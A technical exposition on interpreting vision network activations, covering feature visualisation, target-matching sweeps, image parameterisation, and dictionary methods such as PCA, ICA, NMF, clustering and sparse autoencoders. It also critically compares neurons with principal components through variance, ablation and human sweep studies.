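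Some combinations of channel activations may also be unreachable, whatever the signs of the direction's components. Hamblin and colleagues tested this by optimising images for 60 evenly spaced directions in the plane spanned by two GoogLeNet units, with five random starts for each direction. They chose pairs of units whose activations on ImageNet photographs had the highest, lowest or closest-to-zero correlation in their layer.

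The most negatively correlated pair of units in an early layer, conv2d2, responded to stripes in opposite orientations. The search found images for most combinations of positive and negative activations, but it was very difficult to make both units positive, the only combination in which both signals pass the ReLU. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to prevent this combination. Another negatively correlated pair didn't show this difficulty, so a negative correlation in photographs doesn't mean that two units can't both be positive.

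Two units with zero correlation can still constrain each other. In one uncorrelated pair, raising one unit near the limits of activation lowered the other proportionally, while in another pair nearly every combination was possible. These are only a few selected pairs, but they illustrate a risk for decorrelated directions. If the image for a direction contains only some of the patterns expected from its weights, the missing patterns may be incompatible with those present, in which case a different random start won't help.

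### Matching a target instead of maximising

Maximisation shows only the ends of a direction. To see what happens in between, Dey and colleagues chose evenly spaced points along each component, from the lowest to the highest value that they had observed, and made an image for each point. For a principal component $v_i$ and mean activation $\mu$, the targets are

$$a(t) = \mu + t\,v_i.$$

They match targets because maximisation makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single basis vector. In the fur and wheels example, the score on the first principal component is $0.894(f_1 + f_2)$, so ten units of fur without wheels score as well as five units of each, and the search will produce whichever is easier. The target $\mu + t v_1$ requires equal amounts of both, 0.56 units each for $t = 1$. Matching also keeps the other components at their average and the coordinate $t$ within the range of real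 photographs, whereas maximisation has no natural stopping point.

Dey and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, averaged over all positions:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{a \cdot h^{(p)}(x)}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert h^{(p)}(x) \rVert}.$$

This rewards images that reproduce the whole combination at every position, so an image with wheels on one side and windows on the other no longer scores as well as one with both together. They also tried matching the target at a single position but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

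The drawback of the cosine is that it ignores the target's length. With a mean of (2.5, 2.5), moving along $d$ changes the direction of $a(t)$ from 45 degrees at $t = 0$ to 29 degrees at $t = 1$ and 16 degrees at $t = 2$, so the images can differ. Moving along $s$, which is parallel to the mean, only makes $a(t)$ longer, so every point has the same objective and any differences between the images come from the random starts. The same would happen on the positive side of any component if the mean were zero. A component that mainly reflects the overall level of activity could therefore look meaningless in a cosine sweep even though it accounts for much of the variance.

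Minimising the squared distance $\lVert h - a(t) \rVert^2$ avoids this because it accounts for length. The group's later method uses Euclidean distance to choose patches of real photographs instead of synthesising images. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* to test whether people could tell an ordered sweep from a shuffled one.

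Another problem with synthesised sweeps is that each image is optimised separately, so an eye or a wheel may change position between neighbouring images and distract from the change along the direction. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert interpolated between channels in *Feature Visualization*, they let the images share part of their parameterisation and added a small term that rewarded similar activations in a lower layer. This makes a sweep easier to follow, but it also makes neighbouring images more alike by construction, so a smooth transition is weak evidence that the direction represents one continuous property.

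### The coordinates of the image

The search can store the image as pixels or in other coordinates. If $z$ holds the coordinates and a matrix $P_z$ turns them into pixels, so that $x = P_z z$, one step of gradient ascent on $z$ changes the pixels by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, P_z P_z^T\, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The extra factor $P_z P_z^T$, known as a preconditioner, makes steps larger in some directions of image space than in others. If $P_z$ is invertible, the peaks of $f$ stay where they were, but a search from the same start may reach a different one.

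*Feature Visualization* optimises the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves. The correlation between neighbouring pixels is about the same everywhere in a photograph, and the convolution theorem implies that Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated when this is so. The paper also scales the frequencies to have equal energy. Slow changes across the picture, which dominate natural images, then get larger steps than fine detail.

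Fourier coefficients don't remove the correlations between red, green and blue. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these in the training photographs and factored the colour covariance matrix as $\Sigma_c = LL^T$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix called the Cholesky factor. Multiplying uncorrelated colour coordinates by $L$ gives colours with the measured covariance. For two colours with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9,

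$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad LL^T\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A gradient that would raise only red now raises green almost as much, just as red and green usually both increase in a brighter patch of a photograph. The algebra is the same as for whitening the activations, but it is applied to the image instead of the target.

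Decorrelated coordinates reduce high-frequency noise, which comes partly from strided convolutions and pooling. Both operations shrink the grid and leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. When Dey and colleagues optimised pixels directly, their images resembled noise. It is unclear whether better coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different peaks. Olah and colleagues saw ordinary searches continue to improve over very long runs, which suggests that those searches had not finished. But with all other regularisers switched off, the decorrelated coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise.

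The other important technique is to shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at random before each step, so that patterns that raise $f$ only in one exact alignment lose their advantage. Unlike a change of coordinates, this alters the objective, which becomes the average of $f(\tau(x))$ over the random transformations $\tau$.

For the 2017 article, the search ran for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05 and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. It then shifted the image by up to 8 more pixels and cropped the padding. *Simple Activation Atlas* makes much smaller images, 80 pixels wide, using 512 steps and rotations of up to 20 degrees.

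A researcher comparing bases should keep all these settings the same, including the image size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. The atlas notebook can run several attempts and keep the one with the highest score, so giving principal components five attempts and channels only one would favour the components. The optimiser can also affect the comparison, because plain gradient ascent takes longer steps for directions with large gradients and may get further with high-variance components in the same number of steps. Adam largely cancels such differences in scale.

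### What newer methods change

Much of the later work has tried to keep images closer to natural photographs. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a 2023 method called MACO, which fixes the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients at values typical of natural images and optimises only their phases. Unlike a change of coordinates, this excludes most images from the search, perhaps including the one that activates the target most. Zhu and Cangelosi instead optimised all the Fourier coefficients, for 1,000 steps. They also extended the approach to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector, and they treated each entry of the vectors as a channel.

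*VITAL* (2025) optimises an image to match the activations of real photographs instead of maximising an activation. To visualise a class, it records the activations of 50 photographs of that class in several layers. Within each channel, it sorts each photograph's activations over all positions, averages the sorted lists over the photographs, and adjusts the synthetic image until its sorted activations are similar to the average. To visualise an intermediate neuron, it uses the image patches that excite the neuron most, and weights the activations by their relevance to that neuron.

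*VITAL*'s class images are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified the correct class for 67% of its images of ResNet-50 classes, compared with 13% for MACO, 7% for plain Fourier optimisation and 69% for real photographs. But since *VITAL* imitates photographs of the class, some of this recognisability comes from the photographs rather than from what the network has learned. The images lost their coherence when the method used randomly chosen photographs unrelated to the class.

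The advantage is smaller for intermediate neurons, which matter more for the choice of basis. For 90 neurons in ResNet-50, *VITAL* compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. A synthetic image activated the neuron more strongly than one of those photographs about 56% of the time for *VITAL*, 31% for Fourier optimisation and 26% for MACO. Participants in user studies nevertheless had low confidence in *VITAL*'s images for these neurons, and *VITAL* reports that matching distributions can lose local detail.

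*VITAL* can also visualise directions that mix channels. In each reference photograph, it finds the position where the activation vector has the highest cosine similarity with the direction, then traces back which earlier activations contributed. It uses the direction to choose which photographs and activations to imitate, rather than maximising the direction itself. The image may therefore include things that merely tend to accompany the direction in photographs, which optimisation was supposed to prevent. Weighting activations by relevance should reduce this problem, and in tests on class images it tended to remove the background.

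The matching step also depends on the neuron basis, because it sorts each channel separately. Suppose two channels have activations (1, 0) at one position and (0, 1) at another. The sorted lists are the same as for (1, 1) and (0, 0), so within that layer the method cannot distinguish channels that fire together from channels that alternate. The two cases do differ along the sum direction $s$. Rotating the activations before sorting would change the loss, so a comparison of bases with *VITAL* would not treat channels and mixed directions the same way, even with identical settings.

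## When decorrelation is not enough: independent components, non-negative factors and sparse dictionaries

A covariance matrix determines decorrelated directions only up to a rotation. PCA fixes the rotation by requiring the directions to be orthogonal, but there is no particular reason to expect a network's features to be orthogonal. Other methods drop that requirement and choose directions using independence, sparsity or other properties of the activations.

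These methods still assume that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a vision transformer in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the vector for a picture of both. The resemblance was statistically significant across ten further examples, while adding the pixels showed no such effect. The test is small, but it makes the assumption a reasonable starting point.

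Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write several of the methods as versions of one problem. If $A$ is the table of activation vectors, one per row, they look for matrices $Z$ and $D$ that minimise

$$\lVert A - Z D^T \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of squared errors over the whole table. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Each row of $Z$ holds one patch's code, which is the amount of each direction in that patch. The methods differ in what they allow $Z$ and $D$ to be. The table adds independent component analysis (ICA), which has a different objective but produces the same kind of factorisation.

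| Method | Condition on the codes | Condition on the directions | More directions than channels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | None | Orthogonal | No |
| ICA | As independent as possible | Linearly independent | No |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative entries | No negative entries | Yes |
| K-means clustering | Exactly one entry is 1, the rest are 0 | None | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few non-zero entries, computed by an encoder | Usually unit length | Yes |

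When directions are not orthogonal, each feature has two different vectors. Its column of $D$ is the pattern it adds to the activations, and a second vector gives the feature's strength through its dot product with $h$. For fur, these were $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.75)$ respectively. The column is the right vector for matching a target, and the second vector is the right one for maximising the feature's strength.

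### Independent components

Two features are independent if knowing the strength of one gives no information about the other. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose fur and wheels each appear in 10% of patches, independently and always at the same strength. The principal components measure their sum and their difference, which are uncorrelated. But these components are still strongly dependent, because the sum determines whether the difference is zero. The difference is zero when both features or neither are present, and nonzero when exactly one is.

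ICA uses this dependence to choose the rotation. It first whitens the activations, then looks for directions along which the whitened vectors $z$ are as far as possible from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Mixing independent quantities makes them more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed ones. One measure of the departure is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The objective is then

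$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \left| \, \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot z)^4\big] - 3 \, \right|.$$

In the whitened space, the features lie at 45 degrees to the principal axes. A direction at angle $\theta$ from fur has the coordinate $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. If both features have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, that coordinate has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

The excess kurtosis is $\kappa$ along either feature and $\kappa/2$ along the principal axes. For features present in 10% of patches, these values are 5.1 and 2.6, so the search for the highest value ends at the fur and wheel directions, 45 degrees from the principal axes. Undoing the whitening returns the original feature directions, which are 53 degrees apart.

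If the features were Gaussian, $\kappa$ would be zero at every angle and there would be nothing to maximise. Rare features avoid this problem because they are far from Gaussian. But whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated, so ICA cannot return wheels and car windows as separate components if they tend to occur together. It also returns no more components than there are channels, so it can't separate three colours in a plane.

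Dey and colleagues also ran ICA on their artificial bank of stripe filters. With either three or six components, ICA recovered frequency, angle and phase, whereas PCA had missed angle. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, ICA with 16 components covered all seven properties they were looking for, whereas PCA covered five and six.

The scikit-learn software they used normally reduces the activations to the leading principal components before running ICA. If they kept that default, PCA and ICA worked within the same 16 dimensions and differed only in their directions within that space. The stripe frequency that PCA missed in the first layer would then have been spread over several of its components. Because of this reduction, asking for 20 components instead of 16 can also change all the independent components, while the first 16 principal components stay the same.

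The evidence for ICA is encouraging but limited. The researchers themselves again judged the images, and 16 sweeps of 32 images each gave them many chances to find what they were looking for. They ran no control sweeps along random directions. Because the expected properties came from a study of individual channels, the test can show that ICA recovers properties already found in channels, but not that it improves on channels. For higher layers, they had no list of expected properties and did not attempt the comparison.

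### Non-negative factors

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the same reconstruction error with no negative entries in $Z$ or $D$:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \lVert A - Z D^T \rVert_F^2.$$

With non-negative factors, directions can add to one another but can't cancel. A direction such as "wheels without windows", with a negative weight on the window channel, is impossible. Every direction is a mixture of channels that are active together, and since a code can't be negative, each direction needs only one image. The codes don't have to be uncorrelated, so wheels and car windows can remain separate even if they usually occur together.

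The drawback of NMF is that many different factorisations can be equally good. After a ReLU, the neuron basis is already a perfect non-negative factorisation, because every activation vector is a sum of channels in non-negative amounts. NMF with as many directions as channels may therefore just return the neuron basis. In the fur and wheels example, suppose that the strengths are never negative and that some patches contain only fur and others only wheels. NMF with two directions has to return fur, which lies along the edge of the permitted region, but its second direction can lie anywhere between wheels, at 53 degrees, and channel 2, at 90 degrees, with zero error. Using fewer directions than channels narrows the choice but makes the reconstruction worse.

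Dey and colleagues found none of the three known properties with NMF. The images along each direction showed no meaningful variation, which they thought might be because NMF does not allow negative values. Another possible explanation is that their cosine objective ignores the target's length. If they held all the other codes at zero, the points along an NMF direction differed only in length, so the images could differ only by chance. The lack of variation would then be due to the sweep rather than NMF. With a fourth method, locally linear embedding, which tries to preserve each point's relation to its neighbours, the images varied a great deal but without any apparent pattern.

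Plain NMF also requires non-negative activations, which rules out many newer networks. Fel and colleagues therefore used semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the directions but not in the codes, and convex NMF, which builds each direction from a weighted average of real activation vectors.

### Cluster centres

K-means clustering assigns every activation vector to one of $K$ groups and represents it by the group's average, or centroid. It minimises

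$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - c_{k(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $c_{k(i)}$ is the centroid of the group to which vector $i$ belongs. There can be more centroids than channels, but each vector gets only one, so nothing is left of the idea that a patch combines several features. If ten features occur independently, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and K-means would need a centroid for each to describe them all. A centroid resembles a cell of an activation atlas: it shows what typically occurs together without breaking it into parts.

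Clustering nevertheless did best in the comparison by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They took an early layer with 256 channels from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged each channel over all positions. For each direction $u$, they found the five dataset images with the highest activation, $x_1, \dots, x_5$, and computed an interpretability index,

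$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \text{average over pairs of } \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

The index is high if the five images look alike. The main similarity measure was LPIPS, which compares images by their activations in another trained network. LPIPS is a distance, so the index values are negative, and values nearer zero are better.

| Directions | Mean interpretability index |
|---|---|
| K-means centroids | −0.0159 |
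| Best sparse autoencoder | −0.0188 |
| Neurons, PCA, ICA, NMF | Below K-means (shown only in a chart) |

The sparse autoencoder also scored above the neurons. Changing the number of centroids from 128 to 256 or 512 made no visible difference, and the index fell sharply at points between two centroids. Klindt and colleagues also summed pairs of neurons to see whether the sum was more interpretable than either one. Most sums were less interpretable, but a good fraction were more so. Correlated pairs improved slightly more often, but some uncorrelated pairs also gave very interpretable sums, so correlation between channels is a poor guide to which ones to combine.

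There are two reasons for caution about the ranking. To validate the index, the researchers used LPIPS to predict which of two photographs people would say excites a neuron. Agreement with people reached at most 0.71 in early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and was worse in later ones. The index may also favour centroids, because in some of their analyses Klindt and colleagues ranked images by their distance from a centroid. Five images near a centroid have similar values in all 256 channels, while the five highest images for a single channel need to agree only in that channel, so the images near the centroid are likely to look more alike.

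They also found a gap between neurons and centroids in an untrained network, so the gap alone cannot show that the centroids are features the network has learned. Training did shift what the directions captured from simple properties, such as colour, towards object category. Because the index uses photographs, it also does not show whether synthesised images would be clearer for centroids than for channels.

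### Sparse dictionaries

Superposition calls for more directions than channels, and then the codes stop being unique, as when dark red and salmon pink fell on the same point in the colour example. To choose between such codes, sparse coding adds a penalty on their size:

$$\min_{Z,\,D} \sum_i \lVert h_i - D z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert d_k \rVert = 1.$$

Here $z_i$ is the code of vector $i$, $\lVert z_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of its absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The directions must have unit length, or the penalty could be avoided by making the codes small and the directions long. The penalty is $1/3$ for dark red (one third red) and $7/3$ for salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue), so the result is dark red. This is correct if the features are sparse and wrong if the patch contained all three colours.

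The penalty also resolves the ambiguity in NMF. If the directions are fur and wheels, the penalty for a patch is proportional to $f_1 + f_2$. If they are fur and channel 2, the code for the same patch is $(f_1 + 0.6f_2,\; 0.8f_2)$, and the penalty is proportional to $f_1 + 1.4f_2$. Both pairs reconstruct the patch perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the true features, fur and wheels.

*From superposition to sparse codes* uses the theory of compressed sensing to limit how many features a layer can hold. If there are $N$ features and at most $K$ are active at once, the number of channels $M$ must exceed a constant times $K \log(N/K)$. For 10,000 features, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 124 with 20 active and about 782 with 200 active. Ignoring the constant, a layer with 512 channels would have enough room in the first case but not in the second. The condition guarantees only that good codes exist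 when the directions are known. Finding the directions is a separate and harder problem.

Solving for every code separately is slow, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a small network that computes the code in one step:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

Training adjusts the weights and the constants $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ to minimise $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. A single encoding layer is fast but too simple to recover the best codes, as *From superposition to sparse codes* explains, citing a proof. The penalty also shrinks the codes. For one direction with true strength $f$, minimising $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = f - \lambda/2$, so every active feature comes out too weak. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by making the codes sparse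 in other ways. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the $K$ largest values in each code and sets the rest to zero.

To visualise a feature, the search can maximise its activation $z_k$. This uses the encoder's weights, which can subtract the contribution of overlapping features, as $(1, -0.75)$ did for fur. Most features are inactive on most images, probably including the random noise at the start of the search. If the feature is inactive on that noise, the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Maximising the value before the encoder's ReLU avoids this problem.

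Minimising the penalty can produce features that combine concepts. If fur and wheels often occur together at equal strength, adding a third direction for the combination lowers the penalty for such a patch from 2 to 1.79. An SAE with spare capacity may therefore learn "fur with wheels" as a separate feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging among the known failures of SAEs. Two others are splitting, where one concept is divided among several features, and absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers.

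### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, the network whose channels researchers had studied most closely. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many directions as its layer had channels. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and have weak activations. In layers 3a and 3b, she used only one of each layer's parallel convolutions. She then made optimised images for the features and looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the highest.

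Layer 3b contains a family of channels that detect curves, each at its own preferred orientation. Earlier work had found no channel for some orientations. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and radii and recorded the responses. Some SAE features closely matched the known channels, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Visualising single neurons could not show these other features, however good the images, because no single channel corresponds to them.

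Her other examples are channels that respond to a mix of patterns. One channel in the second layer had been impossible to classify, and the SAE split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. In layer 3b, a channel that detects boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

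One channel in layer 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into one feature for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that whether a viewer sees two features or three depends on the sparsity penalty the researcher chose.

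The new curve detectors raise a similar doubt. Orientation is continuous, and a curve between two preferred orientations may weakly activate channels on both sides. If it activates two channels at strength 1 each, coding it with those channels has a penalty of 2, while coding it with a new direction halfway between them has a penalty of only 1.41. An SAE could therefore add detectors at intermediate orientations even if the network has no separate features there. The features describe the layer's response to curves well, but their number may depend as much on the dictionary as on the network. Gorton calls her paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. She believes the examples are representative, but confirming this would require a count and a comparison to channels.

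### Different runs, different directions

PCA gives the same directions every time for the same data, apart from signs and ties between equal variances. An SAE starts from random weights, and Fel and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on them. They trained each method four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the directions to maximise the average cosine between partners. An average of 1 means the two runs found the same directions.

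The table gives their results for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions. The last column comes from a separate test with objects the researchers had chosen in advance.

| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability across runs | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE (sum penalty) | 84% | 0.71 | 80% |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 81% |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 | 83% |
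| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 | 94% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability near 0.5 as half of the directions recurring and half being new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every direction turned by 60 degrees. In either case, an image made for a direction from one training run may have no counterpart in the next, so it is sensible to train several SAEs and visualise only the directions that recur. Even the best of these dictionaries misses a tenth of the variance, and no image made from them can show what the missing part contained. Dead directions, which are never active on any image, were less of a problem here, as the standard and TopK SAEs had none.

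The remedy that Fel and colleagues propose is to build the directions out of real activations. In an archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of points from the data:

$$D^T = WC.$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 K-means centroids of the activations, and each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of centroids. Only $W$ changes during training. The relaxed version adds a small correction $\Lambda$ of limited length, giving $D^T = WC + \Lambda$, so the directions can move slightly outside the range of these averages. This version reconstructs the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE and is nearly as stable as the NMF variants.

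Some of that stability may come from how training starts. In the published pseudocode, every run starts the first direction at the first centroid, the second at the second, and so on. If the runs also share their centroids, they all start with the same dictionary, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the directions exist in the data. The restriction to averages can also exclude a correct answer. Suppose the activations are uncentred and taken after a ReLU, and wheels never appear without some road. Every average that contains wheels then also contains road, and only the correction term can bring the direction closer to wheels alone.

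The test with known objects is better evidence, because stability alone doesn't make a direction meaningful. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of images, in which each image was a collage of four objects, such as gems. They gave each method as many directions as there were kinds of object, then looked for the direction that best predicted whether each kind was present. The archetypal SAEs reached about 95% on all four networks. On DINOv2, PCA reached 80%, ICA 81% and K-means 77%, so on this test the independent directions from ICA and the sparse ones from K-means were little or no better than PCA's decorrelated ones.

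The scores are inflated because most objects are absent from most images. With four objects out of 20, a direction that never responds is right 80% of the time, and with four out of nine, 56% of the time. K-means, which did best in the comparison by Klindt and colleagues, came close to last here. This makes sense because its codes allow only one active direction per image, and each image contained four objects. The ranking of methods depends a good deal on whether the test measures how well they find similar-looking images or separate components.

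### How large a dictionary should be

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 against attributes that people had labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They first found the set of SAE features that together best predicted each attribute. Then they made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, for example a solid belly and a striped one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should. The second test is stricter, because a feature can predict striped bellies by responding to something else that birds with striped bellies have in common.

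Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes, and moderate sizes gave the best compromise. This is a good reason not to make the dictionary as large as possible, even when the aim is to find a direction for every feature. Klotz and colleagues also report that, of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

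A second 2026 study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues), casts doubt on the usual shortcuts for choosing among dictionaries. Software captioned each part of an image. A language model used the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated an SAE feature to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects. The same model or another then used that hypothesis to predict the feature's activations on ten other images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and a user study supported it as a measure of interpretability.

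This score did not correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between directions, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A dictionary that reconstructs well with few active features can therefore give directions that people cannot interpret. The captions also limit the test, because a feature may detect a clear visual pattern that captions rarely mention, such as a curve at a particular angle. For early layers like those Gorton studied, optimised images and artificial stimuli are probably more informative than a score based on words.

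## Comparing neurons with other directions: variance, ablation and human tests

Two studies have tested with human participants whether other directions in image classifiers are easier to interpret than neurons. Dey and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with directions from non-negative matrix factorisation. Neurons did worse in both studies, but the studies measured different things, and neither showed participants an optimised image.

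### Variance explained

Dey and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the network does. A layer's equation would be a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody could interpret it. They argue that explaining single neurons sacrifices both qualities, and they tested this on AlexNet using activations recorded before the ReLU.

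Their first measure of completeness is the share of a layer's variance that the top $k$ directions account for. For a basis $v_1, \dots, v_n$, sorted from highest variance to lowest, this is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}(h \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(h \cdot v_j)}.$$

The main example is fc1, the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers. Each of its 4,096 neurons takes input from the whole image, so a channel and a spatial neuron are the same thing. Accounting for 80% of the variance takes 42 principal components (1% of the total) or 2,782 neurons (68%).

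The first $k$ principal components always account for at least as much variance as any $k$ neurons, because no other $k$ orthogonal directions can account for more. The two bases account for equal variance for every $k$ only if the neurons are uncorrelated, so the gap measures how correlated the neurons are, not how interpretable either basis is. Even weak correlations produce a large gap in a wide layer. If 4,096 neurons all had unit variance and every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the first principal component would account for 10% of the variance and each neuron for 0.02%.

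The figure of 2,782 also understates how informative the neurons are. The measure counts only each neuron's own variance, although a correlated neuron also carries information about the others. In the earlier table of four activation vectors, channel A accounts for 50% of the variance by this measure. Its correlation with channel B is 0.6, so it also predicts 36% of B's variance, which brings the total to 68%. The sum direction $s$ accounts for 80%. Principal components are still the more compact summary, but by a smaller margin.

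The number of components also depends heavily on the threshold. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unimportant neurons, needed 2,234 of 4,096 components to reach 95% of the variance in AlexNet's next fully connected layer. The two figures come from different layers, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a small number of components can cover most of the variance while thousands of directions account for the rest.

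### Removing directions from the network

The second measure of completeness is ablation, which removes directions from a layer's activations and records how much the network's accuracy falls. In its simplest form, ablating $k$ orthogonal directions replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i.$$

Dey and colleagues ablated more and more directions in each layer of AlexNet, starting with those of highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons.

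This is stronger evidence than the variance comparison. PCA uses neither the class labels nor the later layers, so its leading components need not affect the network's output. For example, a component could have high variance because photographs differ in brightness, yet have little effect on classification.

Still, the two measures are not fully independent. Removing 42 components from fc1 removes 80% of the variance, whereas removing 42 neurons removes far less. The remaining neurons can also make up for missing ones with which they are correlated. A fairer comparison would remove equal amounts of variance, for example 42 components against 2,782 neurons. If accuracy then fell by the same amount, the only advantage of principal components would be that they capture the same variance with fewer directions.

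There is a more basic limit on what either measure can show about individual directions. Let the columns of $V_k$ be the first $k$ components, and let $Q$ be any $k \times k$ rotation. The rotated directions $V_kQ$ satisfy

$$(V_kQ)(V_kQ)^T = V_kQQ^TV_k^T = V_kV_k^T,$$

so ablating all $k$ of them has exactly the same effect as ablating the original components. They also account for the same total variance. One could therefore replace the 42 components with 42 arbitrary mixtures of them without changing the result at $k = 42$, although images made for the mixtures might look completely different. Dey and colleagues accurately describe their measures as concerning "subspace completeness". The results suggest that the leading components span an important part of activation space, but not that the components are the right axes within it.

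Researchers can also run the test in reverse, keeping the leading components and discarding the rest. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports recovering most of a model's performance with relatively few components. Harlev and colleagues similarly trained separate classifiers on the leading components of a small ResNet. In the early blocks, a classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours was most accurate with about 100 components and became considerably worse as more were added, while a support vector machine kept improving. The low-variance components therefore hurt one classifier but helped the other. Ablation inside the network avoids this ambiguity because the network's own later layers process the remaining components.

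### Ordered and shuffled sweeps

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues asked 22 people to look at sweeps along principal components and neurons. Each sweep ran from the lowest to the highest observed value, as in their 2020 paper, but showed the image patches with the closest activation vectors instead of synthesised images. Participants saw two versions of each sweep, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and chose the one that changed coherently from left to right. Someone who could see no pattern would be right half the time.

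On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. The paper's abstract describes the components as "significantly more interpretable than neurons".

The method of choosing patches may have contributed to this result. In centred coordinates, the target at point $t$ along $v$ is $tv$, and the squared distance from an activation vector $h$ to this target is

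$$\lVert h - tv \rVert^2 = (h \cdot v - t)^2 + \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2,$$

where $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$. Only the first term depends on $t$. For a single neuron in a wide layer, the second term covers thousands of other neurons and can easily dominate.

In the invented layer of 4,096 neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.1, a typical activation vector is about 64 units from the mean. A sweep of two standard deviations either side of the mean covers 81 units along the first principal component but only 4 units along a neuron. The neuron's targets are so close together that the same few patches could be nearest to all of them. The ordered and shuffled versions would then look almost identical, even if the neuron detected something clear. Real neurons sometimes have rare, very high activations, which would lengthen their sweeps, so the problem may be milder in AlexNet.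 Choosing patches by their value along $v$ alone would avoid the problem.

Recording activations before the ReLU may also put neurons at a disadvantage. Part of a neuron's sweep then covers negative values. The ReLU replaces these with zero, so training does little to keep them in a meaningful order, but participants had to judge the whole sweep.

Even with better patches, the task would measure how smoothly patches change along an axis, not whether the axis represents one concept. In the fur and wheels example, the first component combines both features equally. A sweep along it might run from patches with neither feature to patches with both, and participants could easily put these in order. They could also easily order patches that run from plain to cluttered, whatever mixture of features produced the clutter.

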